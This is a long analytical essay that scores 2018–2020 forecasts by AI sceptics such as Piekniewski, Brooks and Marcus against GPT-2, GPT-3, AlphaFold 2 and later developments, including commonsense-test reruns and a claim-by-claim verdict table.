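Training reduces the total error over all the examples, and dangerous situations on the road are rare. Suppose that 99,999 moments of driving are ordinary, with an error of 0.01 each, and one is very strange, with an error of 5. Getting the strange one right would lower the total by about 0.5%. Improving the ordinary ones by 1% would lower it by twice as much, so training would tend to improve the ordinary ones instead. Piekniewski added that Tesla's data would probably contain too few strange moments, because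 drivers avoid them, and that the mix of situations would change as more cars drove themselves. Tesla's network might also be unable to represent what it needed to learn, or be too large for the computer in the car.

Piekniewski took the argument further two years later in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021). He thought Teslas would be much safer with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and that Musk had dismissed as a crutch. But even with an accurate three-dimensional map, he argued, a car would not know which objects might move or what the people around it intended. He wrote that nobody in AI had "the slightest clue" how to match the human brain at this.

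His specific predictions about driving were good. In 2019 he put the chance of Musk's million robotaxis appearing in 2020 at zero, and none appeared. The argument is a weaker reason to ignore language models. They also fail in unusual cases, but a person can delete a bad sentence from a draft.

Piekniewski relied on a similar distinction in May 2021, when he predicted that AI would probably replace cashiers. His own company, Accel Robotics, was working on this, and he thought it would succeed because mistakes in a shop don't carry the liability of mistakes on the road. By the same reasoning, an unreliable text generator could be useful wherever its mistakes are easy to correct.

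### AlphaFold 2 as "some progress"

In December 2020, Piekniewski wrote in *AI Update, Late 2020* that DeepMind had shown "some progress" on a problem of high practical importance. He was glad that it was using its resources on something that might benefit people, unlike Go. In 2018 he had complained that DeepMind's work applied only to games, so this was a partial concession, though he did not say that he was revising his earlier view.

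He had two reservations. The first was that protein folding in general is, as he understood it, NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. He therefore doubted that DeepMind had "solved" it, though he admitted that he was not an expert. But NP-hardness applies to the general problem, in which the sequence can be anything. Many real proteins fold by themselves in seconds or less, which suggests that evolution has favoured sequences that fold easily. A program can predict those well and still fail on the hardest cases that a mathematician could construct.

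AlQuraishi, a specialist who had made his own forecast, was much more impressed. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalled speculating after the 2018 round that the median score would reach between 70 and 90 in 2022. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median was around 80, but it was 92.4.

Piekniewski's other reservation was cost. DeepMind had lost $649 million in 2019, and its parent company had forgiven a loan of $1.1 billion. Piekniewski compared such sums to the full budget of a large university and left readers to decide whether the results were still impressive. His example was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose budget of $3.7 billion was more than five times DeepMind's loss. The cost also does not affect how accurate the predictions are or how much they help biologists.

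### A later winter with no new date

Most of Piekniewski's December 2020 post is about companies in trouble. ServiceNow had bought Element AI, a Canadian start-up he had warned about a year earlier, for $230 million, less than the $257 million the company had raised. Uber had handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Piekniewski wrote of "a feeling of decline in the air", but admitted that money was still pouring into some areas.

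He also said the winter would come once everyone realised that self-driving cars were not arriving soon. He wrote that the "money stream will freeze for many years" and that this now seemed inevitable. This forecast is easier to test than the one he made in 2018 because it names a trigger, so people can check whether the trigger occurred and what followed.

Much of the predicted decline in self-driving cars did occur. Brooks (2023) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo, their joint self-driving company, after spending $3.6 billion, and that belief in the cars had dropped significantly over the previous year. In late 2023, General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, stopped operating on American roads, though Google's sister company Waymo carried on. But investment in AI as a whole continued. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard,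 2026 January 01*, doubted that the "massive investments" then going into AI and robotics would pay off. Piekniewski had assumed that investors would judge all of AI by the cars, but many of them invested in other kinds of AI.

Piekniewski was inconsistent about public spending. In May 2019, he called the Ontario government's cuts to AI spending "the first serious frostbite of the incoming winter". In December 2020, he expected public money to replace private money, arguing that governments are always late in a hype cycle. If both cuts and increases are signs of a winter, public spending can't help predict one.

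By May 2021, Piekniewski had admitted that the end of the self-driving dream, and of the AI hype with it, was taking "longer than I anticipated". He was still fairly convinced that it was coming, but gave no new date. He wrote that the hype around deep learning was deflating strongly and that there were fewer flashy headlines, but he attributed the lack of headlines mainly to the pandemic, so it is poor evidence of lost faith in deep learning. He had better technical evidence for his doubts about vision in a paper which found that networks could not reliably learn to tell whether two shapes were the same unless the pictures closely resembled the training data.

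Piekniewski's December 2020 post does not mention GPT-3, and his May 2021 post mentions neither GPT-3 nor AlphaFold 2. GPT-3 is the more important omission because it directly tested his 2018 claim about scaling. That claim covered deep learning in general, so he could not fairly dismiss GPT-3 as irrelevant to driving. He came closest to discussing it in May 2021, when he warned against believing that deep learning would solve everything "with just more data and compute", but GPT-3 could count against his 2018 claim without solving everything.

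### Brooks on GPT-3 in January 2021

Brooks had predicted no big milestones in AI for 2020, and on 1 January 2021 he wrote that there had been none. He thought a major advance should be something an outsider could understand. Geoffrey Hinton, one of deep learning's founders, had been able to explain the technique to non-specialists in a one-hour lecture, and its success on ImageNet in 2012 had shocked everyone. Brooks described the work of 2020 as "down in the weeds" by comparison.

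It is hard to explain how GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 work, but a one-hour lecture could easily cover what each could do.

Brooks classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities" and attacked it in a passage he marked as a rant. Some of his criticism was about the press. The Guardian had published an essay supposedly by GPT-3, which its journalists had assembled from eight outputs of about 500 words each. The published version had about 1,100 words, little more than a quarter of the original text. The editing is a good reason to distrust the essay, but OpenAI's own test of GPT-3's news articles did not depend on such editing, and readers could barely tell those articles from real ones.

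His main objection was that GPT-3 had only words and the relationships between them, with "no model of the world". He thought people read intelligence into its output as they read messages into a ouija board. In a reply to a reader, he said that GPT-3's admirers were "mistaking specific performances for general capabilities". We can safely assume that a person who can discuss an X-ray can also look out of the window and describe the weather, but that assumption fails with AI.

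GPT-3's arithmetic supports him on this point. It could usually add short numbers but not long ones, unlike what we would expect from a person who understood addition. The result is weaker evidence for his statement that there was "really nothing there", because an ability can be narrow but real.

Brooks also claimed that neural networks like GPT-3 dated back to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published a collection of papers called *Automata Studies*. In the preface, they imagined a machine that looks up a suitable response to every possible input in a "dictionary". Such a machine could pass for a thinking person without thinking. The example is a sound warning against judging a machine by its conversation alone.

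GPT-3 can't work by storing a separate answer for every prompt. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, far too many for a network with 175 billion parameters. It has to generalise, as it did on additions that were missing from its training data. Brooks acknowledged that nobody in 1956 knew how to train such a network, and a reader replied that training was the hard part.

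The most testable claim in the rant is that GPT-3's "random rants" would keep it from being "part of any serious product". The claim has no deadline, but a single serious product that included GPT-3 would refute it.

### Whether AlphaFold 2 advanced AI

Brooks was more generous to AlphaFold 2, which he called "a real push forward", but he denied that it had solved the problem. He wrote that it was very good in some cases and very poor in others, and that nobody could know which without already having the right answer. This was wrong, because AlphaFold 2 attaches a confidence score to every residue. DeepMind did not publish its detailed evidence for the score until July 2021, so in January Brooks had reason to ask how well it worked, but not to assume that there was no way to tell.

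Brooks also wrote that AlphaFold 2 did not advance AI or machine learning "at all". A reader who agreed with him argued more convincingly that, because humans are terrible at predicting protein structures, a program that does it well hasn't shown that it can think like a human. This is persuasive if AI means general intelligence, but less so for machine learning, because DeepMind had to design a new kind of network to get the result. A system can also be useful to biologists without bringing general intelligence any closer, so Piekniewski's claim about usefulness would be doubtful even if Brooks was right.

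### Two promises in the comments

The reader who objected to the history of GPT-3 also asked Brooks to discuss how transformers improve with size. The reader pointed out that GPT-3 could do arithmetic and work out what pronouns referred to without specific training in either. Brooks replied that neither GPT-3 nor transformers would have "significant or sustained long term impact", but did not discuss those results. He expected them to join a list of past disappointments that included Cyc, a long project to write down common sense as rules, and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. He said they would never rank with back-propagation or deep learning, but that he would swallow his pride and say so if they turned out "to be worth anything".

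Another reader pointed out that AlphaFold 2 seemed to be based on a transformer, and that people were unlikely to forget a method behind such an impressive result. Brooks thanked the reader, acknowledged he could be wrong, and wrote "hold me to it". He joked that he had 29 years to repent.

Few people in the debate committed themselves so clearly. But "significant" is undefined, and "long term" could mean decades, so a determined defender could say it is still too early to judge. Brooks's later posts are a fairer test, because they show how long he kept believing the claim.

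### From "calm down" to the next big thing

Brooks published his scorecard in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release. "Calm down people", he wrote, saying that neither very powerful AI nor the end of the world was close. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he thought people were again mistaking a new demonstration for a sign that everything had changed, and expected the novelty to wear off once they tried to build real systems.

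His main reason was that users could not know in advance whether an answer would be good, so they had to watch the system constantly. He had made almost the same objection to AlphaFold 2 two years earlier. This time it was sound, because ChatGPT gave both right and wrong answers confidently. But the objection shows only that users have to check the answers, which can still be worth doing.

Two months later, Brooks accepted this himself. He still thought that GPT models could not reason and had no model of the world. But he had heard Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, describe asking an early version which software libraries to use for a project. The answers only had to get Brockman started, so they did not have to be fully accurate. Another acquaintance had said that ChatGPT made him many times more productive. Brooks concluded that unreliable advice was better than none if a smart person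 checked it, and that "much will come from GPT-like systems".

Brooks's view of transformers changed a lot between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 he had listed them with past ideas that had failed to change the world, including Watson, the chess computer Deep Blue and the primal sketch (a theory of vision). In March 2023 he listed those three again, this time with large language models, among technologies that had attracted too much hype, but he wrote that almost every item on the list had had a "long lasting impact". He did not explain why his view of the older ideas had changed.

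He also considered whether he was wrong. He had seen many cycles of hype and had usually been right to dismiss them. He wondered whether he was now "just pattern matching" or was a grumpy old man, and answered "Perhaps". Few of the other sceptics expressed this much self-doubt.

Brooks was firmer about robots, predicting that no viable robotics application would make serious use of GPT models before 2030. He thought a GPT model cannot connect its words to the physical world, so a robot taking orders from one would be like a person listening to Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. Piekniewski had the same concern, but Brooks based a dated forecast on it and did not use it to dismiss what the models could do with text.

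### January 2024

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks (2024) declared the prediction correct, naming large language models, "ChatGPT and its cousins", as the next big thing. He credited the key idea to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and admitted to some luck with the dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also treated the prediction as correct.

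Three years after denying that transformers would have a significant impact, Brooks cited them as the basis of a successful forecast. He had promised to say so if he turned out to be wrong, but he did not mention the denial in his 2024 post. The claim about serious products also proved wrong. In March 2023, Brooks himself had described ChatGPT as GPT-3 set up to answer questions. OpenAI actually built it on GPT-3.5, an improved successor, but the difference doesn't matter because the forecast was meant to apply to transformers in general.

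Brooks also came to use a looser definition of the next big thing. In January 2022 he had seen two or three candidates, but still nothing "completely new", because all of them came out of deep learning. In 2024 he accepted large language models as the next big thing, even though they also came out of deep learning, as he explained in his 2026 scorecard.

Brooks has sometimes changed a definition to his own disadvantage. He had forecast that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he had meant cars with no human help at all. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he agreed to count taxis that get help from remote staff. This made the forecast easier to refute, though he still expected it to hold.

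The 2024 post ended with a new warning: "Get your thick coats now." Brooks wrote that another AI winter, and perhaps a winter for the whole technology industry, might come soon. He hedged with "may" and "perhaps" and gave no date, though he would not have accepted a prediction this vague in his 2018 tables. IFLScience's *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* (2024) presented the warning as a firm forecast for that year. Brooks also saw early signs in 2024 that large language models might have passed the peak of their hype. In January 2026, however, he wrote that AI was at "peak popular hype", so by his own account the earlier signs had been misleading.

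### What Brooks thinks now

In 2021 Brooks told people impressed by GPT-3 to look at the press coverage of Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. By 2025 he had accepted much of what impressed people about language models. In an essay that May, he wrote that they produce far better and more human-like language than any chatbot of the previous sixty years. The essay is quoted in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

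In January 2026 Brooks asked himself whether he had seen large language models coming, and answered "No and yes". He had predicted that something big would arrive, but had no idea what it would be. That fairly describes his 2018 forecast, but leaves out that by January 2021, seven months after GPT-3 became public, he had judged that it would come to nothing.

Brooks still had serious objections. Language models produce text that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt software to Apple's M1 chip, its instructions included calls to functions that did not exist. Training costs had also reached billions of dollars. In 2021 he had thought GPT-3's faults would keep it out of serious products altogether, but he now described these objections as problems that engineers could work on. He thought further training would not necessarily help, and that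 the real progress would come from surrounding the models with mechanisms that limit their output and actions. As an example, he wrote that coding assistants had made "real progress" in a narrow field with a high impact.

Most of Brooks's remaining disagreement with enthusiasts is about speed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he described large language models as the result of sixty years of research, during which people had declared the approach dead many times. He argued that people confuse the pace of research and hype with the pace of adoption. He wrote that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes decades. For example, the operating system Linux dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

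A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that people had no reason to believe it except that they wanted to. His decades of examples are a good reason to expect delays, but they can't rule out an exception. In March 2023 he had worried that he was only matching patterns, and in January 2021 the same kind of reasoning had led him to put transformers on a list with Cyc.

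## How Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 and GPT-3

Brooks and Piekniewski judged the language models mainly on general arguments and a few text samples. Marcus wrote short passages for the models to finish and published the results, with his reasons for calling an ending good or bad. Anyone with access to a later model could give it the same passages and see whether his complaints still held.

### Predicting text and understanding it

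Marcus made his case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay published in The Gradient in January 2020. He treated GPT-2 as a test of an old question in philosophy. Empiricists such as John Locke held that almost all knowledge comes from experience. Nativists, including Marcus, think the mind starts with built-in structure, such as a sense of objects, space and time. GPT-2 started with no knowledge of grammar or the world and learned only from text, so if it could converse and reason, that would strongly support the empiricists.

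He gave GPT-2 credit for fluent sentences, for keeping to a topic and for coping with typing errors. It correctly continued a sentence about growing up in Athens and speaking fluent with "Greek", and did as well for Rome and Shanghai. It usually failed when the right ending depended on keeping track of a situation or on less common facts:

- Marcus put two trophies on a table and added another. GPT-2 made the total five.
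- He put one cookie on each of four plates. GPT-2 counted 24.
- A speaker who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.
- Everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2 concluded that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost.

Yann LeCun had dismissed GPT-2's counting mistakes as a problem only with numbers, which the model had not specifically learned to handle. Marcus replied with passages about animals, places and causes, and GPT-2 failed on most of those too. It was right about 20.6% of the time on a small benchmark he had presented the month before.

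Marcus mainly argued against a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. He answered that prediction is only one part of comprehension. People constantly understand words they did not expect, and Shakespeare's first audience could understand a comparison with a summer's day without having predicted it. Understanding a story means working out who did what, where things are and what follows. A program can learn that a number usually comes after "the total number is" without working out which number.

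This is a good argument against mistaking fluency for understanding, but a weaker reply to Sutskever, who was talking about perfect prediction. Predicting the total reliably requires some way of getting the sum right, so Marcus's examples show that GPT-2 predicted badly but leave open what a much better predictor would lack. He nevertheless concluded that the empiricist experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

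### The same prompts on GPT-3

GPT-3 appeared four months later and used the same approach on a larger scale. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave it Marcus's questions and found the answers satisfactory, according to online notes titled *GPT-3*. Another user presented some of the questions as an interview with Stephen Hawking. In GPT-3's continuations, Hawking correctly answered that a falling anvil would crush a foot, that drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid would be fatal, and that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. But he counted eight cookies on three plates with one cookie each, and GPT-3 then wrote a line in which the interviewer corrected him.

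GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised these answers from Marcus's essay, because Brown and colleagues had collected its web training data between 2016 and 2019, before the essay came out. However, Marcus had described the counting problem on Twitter in October 2019.

The larger dispute was about what counts as a fair test. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, and a two-line prompt could begin a joke, a story or an exam. Branwen's *GPT-3*, a guide to using the model, advises testers to make the kind of text clear and to try several wordings. If GPT-3 responds with a knock-knock joke when asked how many eyes a horse has, Branwen would blame the prompt. The guide traces most failures to too little room for context, poor prompts, the way words are split into tokens, and random sampling. Branwen would consider that language models can't do the task only after ruling these out. Branwen's *The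 Scaling Hypothesis* argues that bad prompts and tokenisation also lowered GPT-3's scores in OpenAI's own tests, especially in arithmetic and common sense.

Sampling matters because the network produces only probabilities, and a separate program picks the tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks unlikely ones. At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest token, so the answer is the same every time. Users could also have the program write several complete answers and keep the one with the highest total probability. A contributor to the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* argued that, at temperature 0, GPT-3 could always get a question wrong that it would almost always get right with this ranking.

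Automatic ranking is fair, since it uses only the model's own probabilities. A person choosing the best answer by hand, however, already knows what is right. One person needed about twenty tries to get the answer eight for the total number of cookies on four plates with two cookies each. If a model has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt, twenty attempts will produce at least one right answer 64% of the time. Enthusiasts who showed only their best samples were therefore giving weak evidence. Marcus had already found that The Economist did this in its published "interview" with GPT-2, where the reporter discarded four less coherent or less funny answers for every one printed.

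### The 157 tests of August 2020

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. The article prints six failures. In one, the prompt describes a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with a stained suit wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", and that GPT-3 had the same basic weaknesses as GPT-2.

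Marcus and Davis also put the complete results online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests based on about 80 passages. Summers-Stay ran most passages twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, which allows more random choices. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. They counted 71 successes (45%), 16 flawed answers (10%) and 70 failures (45%).

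Marcus and Davis rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the passages to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and thrown out every passage it handled well, without recording how many there were. If the game had behaved exactly like GPT-3, GPT-3 would have failed every remaining test. It succeeded on almost half, so the game was a poor substitute. The likely reason, according to Branwen, is that the game's first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2, to stop people using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Marcus and Davis may therefore have selected some passages because GPT-2 failed on them.

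The temperature also made a large difference. In the first 45 tests on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 at temperature 0 and in only 2 of 22 at the more random setting. The forum's complaint about temperature 0 would suggest the opposite, though Summers-Stay did not try ranking several answers. The temperature also affects how representative the article's examples are. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half at temperature 0 and taking the table apart at the other setting. When someone stirred lemonade with a cigarette, one answer ended up describing the founding of a cremation association, and in the other the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article prints the bad answer in both cases but links to the full list, which includes the good ones.

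Marcus and Davis marked some of GPT-3's answers harshly. In one passage, a restaurant customer without a spoon tries to drink soup with eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued with the customer asking to share a neighbour's spoon. They marked this as a failure on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant, though borrowing a spoon is surely more sensible than anything else in the story. Other failures are harder to excuse. When the mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo, GPT-3 once placed the child's birth in Tokyo.

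Marcus and Davis expected the objection that better wording would produce better answers, and tested it. They presented the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They argued that this was little help, because users have "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. That is a convincing point about reliability, but the example was weak evidence either way about what GPT-3 had learned, since a guess between two options would be right half the time. A better test would have also asked the same question about bleach.

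### The reruns of 2022

Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried the published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got five clearly right, including the trophies, the cookies and the language of Mykonos. Alexander called two of the other answers doubtful and two wrong. The new model also corrected four of the six failures in the *MIT Technology Review* article, for instance by taking the legs off the dining table. Alexander concluded that the flaws Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two, in the next model.

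In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had tried only prompts that earlier models had failed, and so could detect improvement but not decline. They tested the new version on 80 passages in June 2022.

| Test | Prompts | Right | Flawed or doubtful | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 | 71 | 16 | 70 |
| Newer GPT-3 on nine of GPT-2's failures, 2022 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
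| Newer GPT-3 on six of GPT-3's failures, 2022 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Newer GPT-3 on the wider set, June 2022 | 80 | 40 | 8 | 32 |

On the wider set, the success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 2022 model handled some passages better. It told the owner of a rain-soaked sack of flour to buy more, where the 2020 model had suggested drying it. But it also got some easy passages wrong that the 2020 model had got right. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, it answered five, while the 2020 model had correctly answered seven. It also said that the child with parents in Barcelona and Tokyo was born in an aeroplane.

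Davis and Marcus agreed that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its mistakes were subtler. Their strict marking hides much of this improvement. One reply was to ask the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork or a straw. They called it fine except for the fork, but marked it as a failure. The tally therefore shows how often answers had no clear mistakes, but is a poor guide to how much the mistakes would matter to a user.

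They also had a sound complaint about selection, although other experiments Davis ran at about the same time show how hard selection is to avoid. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he describes his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 was right. He also says he was confident GPT-3 would do well on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

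These reruns predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models have since become much better at reasoning. The 40% failure rate in June 2022 applies only to one version of GPT-3 and does not establish a limit on the method.

### What a right or wrong answer can show

GPT-3 might have answered a question correctly in 2022 because someone had fixed that question by hand or because a training text discussed it. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a post on a statistics blog, raised this suspicion in March of that year. GPT-3 had earlier given confident nonsense when asked about absurd correlations, such as one between Donald Trump's tweets and prices elsewhere. Now it gave the same sensible reply every time it was asked the same question, that there was no known reason for the correlation.

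However, repeated identical answers are weak evidence of patching, because Davis and Marcus found the new version much less variable in general. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had inserted particular answers. The 32 failures in June 2022 also count against patching, because a company correcting published mistakes one by one would have corrected more of them. Training on a passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One of the six failures in the 2020 article, about buying a toy top for a boy who already has one, came from a 1972 doctoral thesis.

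A wrong answer may also come from the wording of the prompt rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both wrote that people from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, which Marcus counted as a mistake. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a fair guess at what such a speaker would write. When he asked directly for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the answer was English. But poor wording can't explain every failure. One passage from 2022 described a photograph of Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol together, and gave 1918 as the year Klimt died and 1928 as the year Warhol was born. GPT-3 dated the photograph to 1928 or later and missed the contradiction.

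The claim about understanding therefore has to be divided, and these tests support the part about reliability. With both GPT-3 in 2020 and its improved version in 2022, small changes in wording or sampling could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and users could not tell in advance which they would get.

The claim that text prediction brings no progress in reasoning was wrong. In 2018 Marcus had seen "no advance there towards open-ended inference" in learning without labels. GPT-3, which learned from unlabelled text as GPT-2 had, answered questions about trophies, acid and relative size that GPT-2 had failed. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer had gone up from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think that the models had gained "cognitive models of the world".

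Alexander replied that the failures of a small network don't show what a larger one will do, and Marcus's tests don't refute that. But the reruns can't prove that size caused the improvement either, because OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions. Alexander also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a very small sample, but the result shows a problem with arguing that a system has no model of the world because it makes silly mistakes, since the same argument would apply to the child.

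In the reply that Alexander was answering, Marcus had also offered to bet that he and Davis would still find many failures of physical and causal reasoning if they had a day's access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same. The bet would have tested only whether GPT-4 was perfect. In a more useful forecast, Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and he suggested outperforming a ten-year-old as a possible standard.

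The remaining claim is that prediction is not understanding, whatever answers it produces, and no test score can settle it. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes this position in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples*. He doubted that each new model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, but argued that even if it did, this would not show that it was approaching general intelligence. That may be right, but it means a model's failures on the test questions can no longer count as evidence for the claim. Pinker also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except as a demonstration, but people now use language models for all three.

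### AlphaFold 2 and the case for hybrids

Marcus judged AlphaFold 2 quite differently from the language models. In the interview with Hoffmann, he called it neurosymbolic, counting it as an example of the kind of hybrid system he had been recommending. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) had proposed a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach" in February 2020, nine months before AlphaFold 2's result at CASP14.

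AlphaFold 2 fits part of Marcus's proposal. Its design includes so much biology and geometry that it is a poor example of learning from a blank slate, and it supports his view that built-in structure can help a network. It fits the rest less well, because the proposal centred on cognitive models, which represent things in the world and how they relate, and on reasoning with them. AlphaFold 2 has no general store of facts about proteins from which it draws conclusions step by step.

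The label is also broad. Convolutional networks have built-in structure too, but few people would call them neurosymbolic. If ordinary database searches and a specialised design are enough to make a system a hybrid, many successes of deep learning would support Marcus. His 2018 forecast was more demanding. He expected general intelligence to need techniques beyond deep learning, and a program that predicts only protein structures can't confirm that.

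In 2025 Marcus still held that scale alone would not make language models reliable, and he favoured neurosymbolic systems. He also claimed that newer language models, which write and run code while working on an answer, supported his view. He has a reasonable case, because code has explicit variables and rules and so is symbolic in the sense he meant in 2018. But in these systems a trained network writes the code and decides when to run it, so deep learning has a much larger role than he proposed in 2020.

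## Scoring the forecasts claim by claim

The verdict on a forecast depends on the cut-off date. For the forecasts of 2018 to 2020, a natural cut-off is 31 December 2020, a month after the CASP14 announcement. Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is "contradicted" if events had already gone against it by then, "supported" if it could have failed but didn't, "not tested" if nothing in the three years could have decided it, and "cannot be scored" if it lacks a detail needed for scoring, usually a date or a measure.

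The cut-off falls in a pandemic year, but Brooks refused to accept Covid as an excuse for a missed date. He argued that over-optimistic forecasters go wrong because they underestimate what can get in the way, so excusing them because of the pandemic would be like excusing them because the work was harder than they expected. This is a good rule, and it should apply equally to people who forecast a winter.

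GPT-2 and GPT-3 are direct evidence about the scaling claim, and AlphaFold 2 is direct evidence about the usefulness claim. All three bear only partly on the understanding claim. The language models' answers are evidence about reliable reasoning, but they can't settle whether predicting text amounts to understanding it, and AlphaFold 2 had too much biological knowledge built in to show what deep learning can do alone. None of the three is much evidence about the funding claim, because test scores don't measure spending.

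### The score sheet

Brooks's dated entries need separate treatment because many of their dates fall after 2020. The table omits Robin Hanson's 20% figure because it was part of a question, not a prediction.

| Author | Claim | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski | Scaling | A network 1,000 times the size of AlexNet is not qualitatively better | Contradicted | GPT-3 was larger still and could do new tasks from a few examples. |
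| Piekniewski | Scaling | In practice only simulated games supply enough data | Contradicted | GPT-3 learned from web pages and books. |
| Piekniewski | Scaling | Extra compute achieves little without far more data | Not tested | Every GPT-3 model had vastly more data than AlexNet. |
| Piekniewski | Usefulness | DeepMind's results apply only to games | Contradicted | AlphaFold 2 was already helping biologists to solve structures in 2020. |
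| Piekniewski | Understanding | Networks only seem to understand images, and AI needs a new paradigm | Not tested | None of the three systems had to interpret a scene. |
| Piekniewski | Funding | Google's and Facebook's interest is winding down | Not tested | The three results are no evidence about research budgets. |
| Piekniewski | Funding and sentiment | A winter is coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later" | Cannot be scored | He gave no date, no numerical probability and no measure of a winter. |
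| Piekniewski | Sentiment | "Software 2.0" will go the way of expert systems | Cannot be scored | He set no date for the collapse. |
| Marcus | Understanding | Learning without labels brings no advance towards open-ended inference | Contradicted | GPT-3 answered simple reasoning questions that GPT-2 had failed. |
| Marcus | Understanding | Deep learning alone does not reason reliably | Supported | A small change of wording could turn GPT-3's right answers into wrong ones. |
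| Marcus | Understanding | General intelligence will need other techniques as well | Not tested | Nobody had built general intelligence by any method. |
| Marcus | Understanding, with scaling implied | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Cannot be scored | "May" allows either outcome, and he did not define the wall. |
| Marcus | Funding and sentiment | If driverless cars disappoint, AI could face a sharp downturn | Cannot be scored | The cars did disappoint, but "could" is compatible with anything that followed. |
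| Brooks | Sentiment | The hype bubble around deep learning will burst | Not tested | He expected a new bubble in "a few years", and only three had passed. |
| Chollet | Scaling, loosely | Progress is the slowest in five years | Cannot be scored | He was describing the past and named no measure of progress. |
| Pesenti | Scaling | More compute still brings gains | Supported | The GPT-3 models improved as their compute grew. |
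| Pesenti | Scaling, through cost | Compute cannot keep growing tenfold a year | Not tested | One affordable network does not show how long the growth can last. |
| Agüera y Arcas, as Wired explained him | Understanding | Deep learning does not suit many remaining problems | Cannot be scored | "Many" is too loose to check. |
| *Another AI Winter?* | Funding and sentiment | 10% chance of a clear decline in about five years | Not tested | The five years ran until about the end of 2024. |
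| BBC | Sentiment | The hype might be about to cool | Cannot be scored | The article hedged with "might" and gave no date. |
| The Economist | Funding and sentiment | Another full winter is unlikely | Cannot be scored | It gave no date or probability either. |

Several of these verdicts are close. The first verdict depends on reading Piekniewski's claim as one about deep learning in general, since nobody had trained an image network of that size. His post gives some support for this reading, because the passage on scaling also covers translation. He wrote that the big web companies gave translation all the compute it could take, and that Google Translate was still bad, though arguably better than before.

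The claim about compute and data could also be scored the other way. The larger GPT-3 models did better than the smaller ones when trained on the same amount of text, so extra compute helped without more data, which counts against a strong version of the claim. However, the experiment had plenty of text to start with, and Piekniewski was worried about cases where data is scarce.

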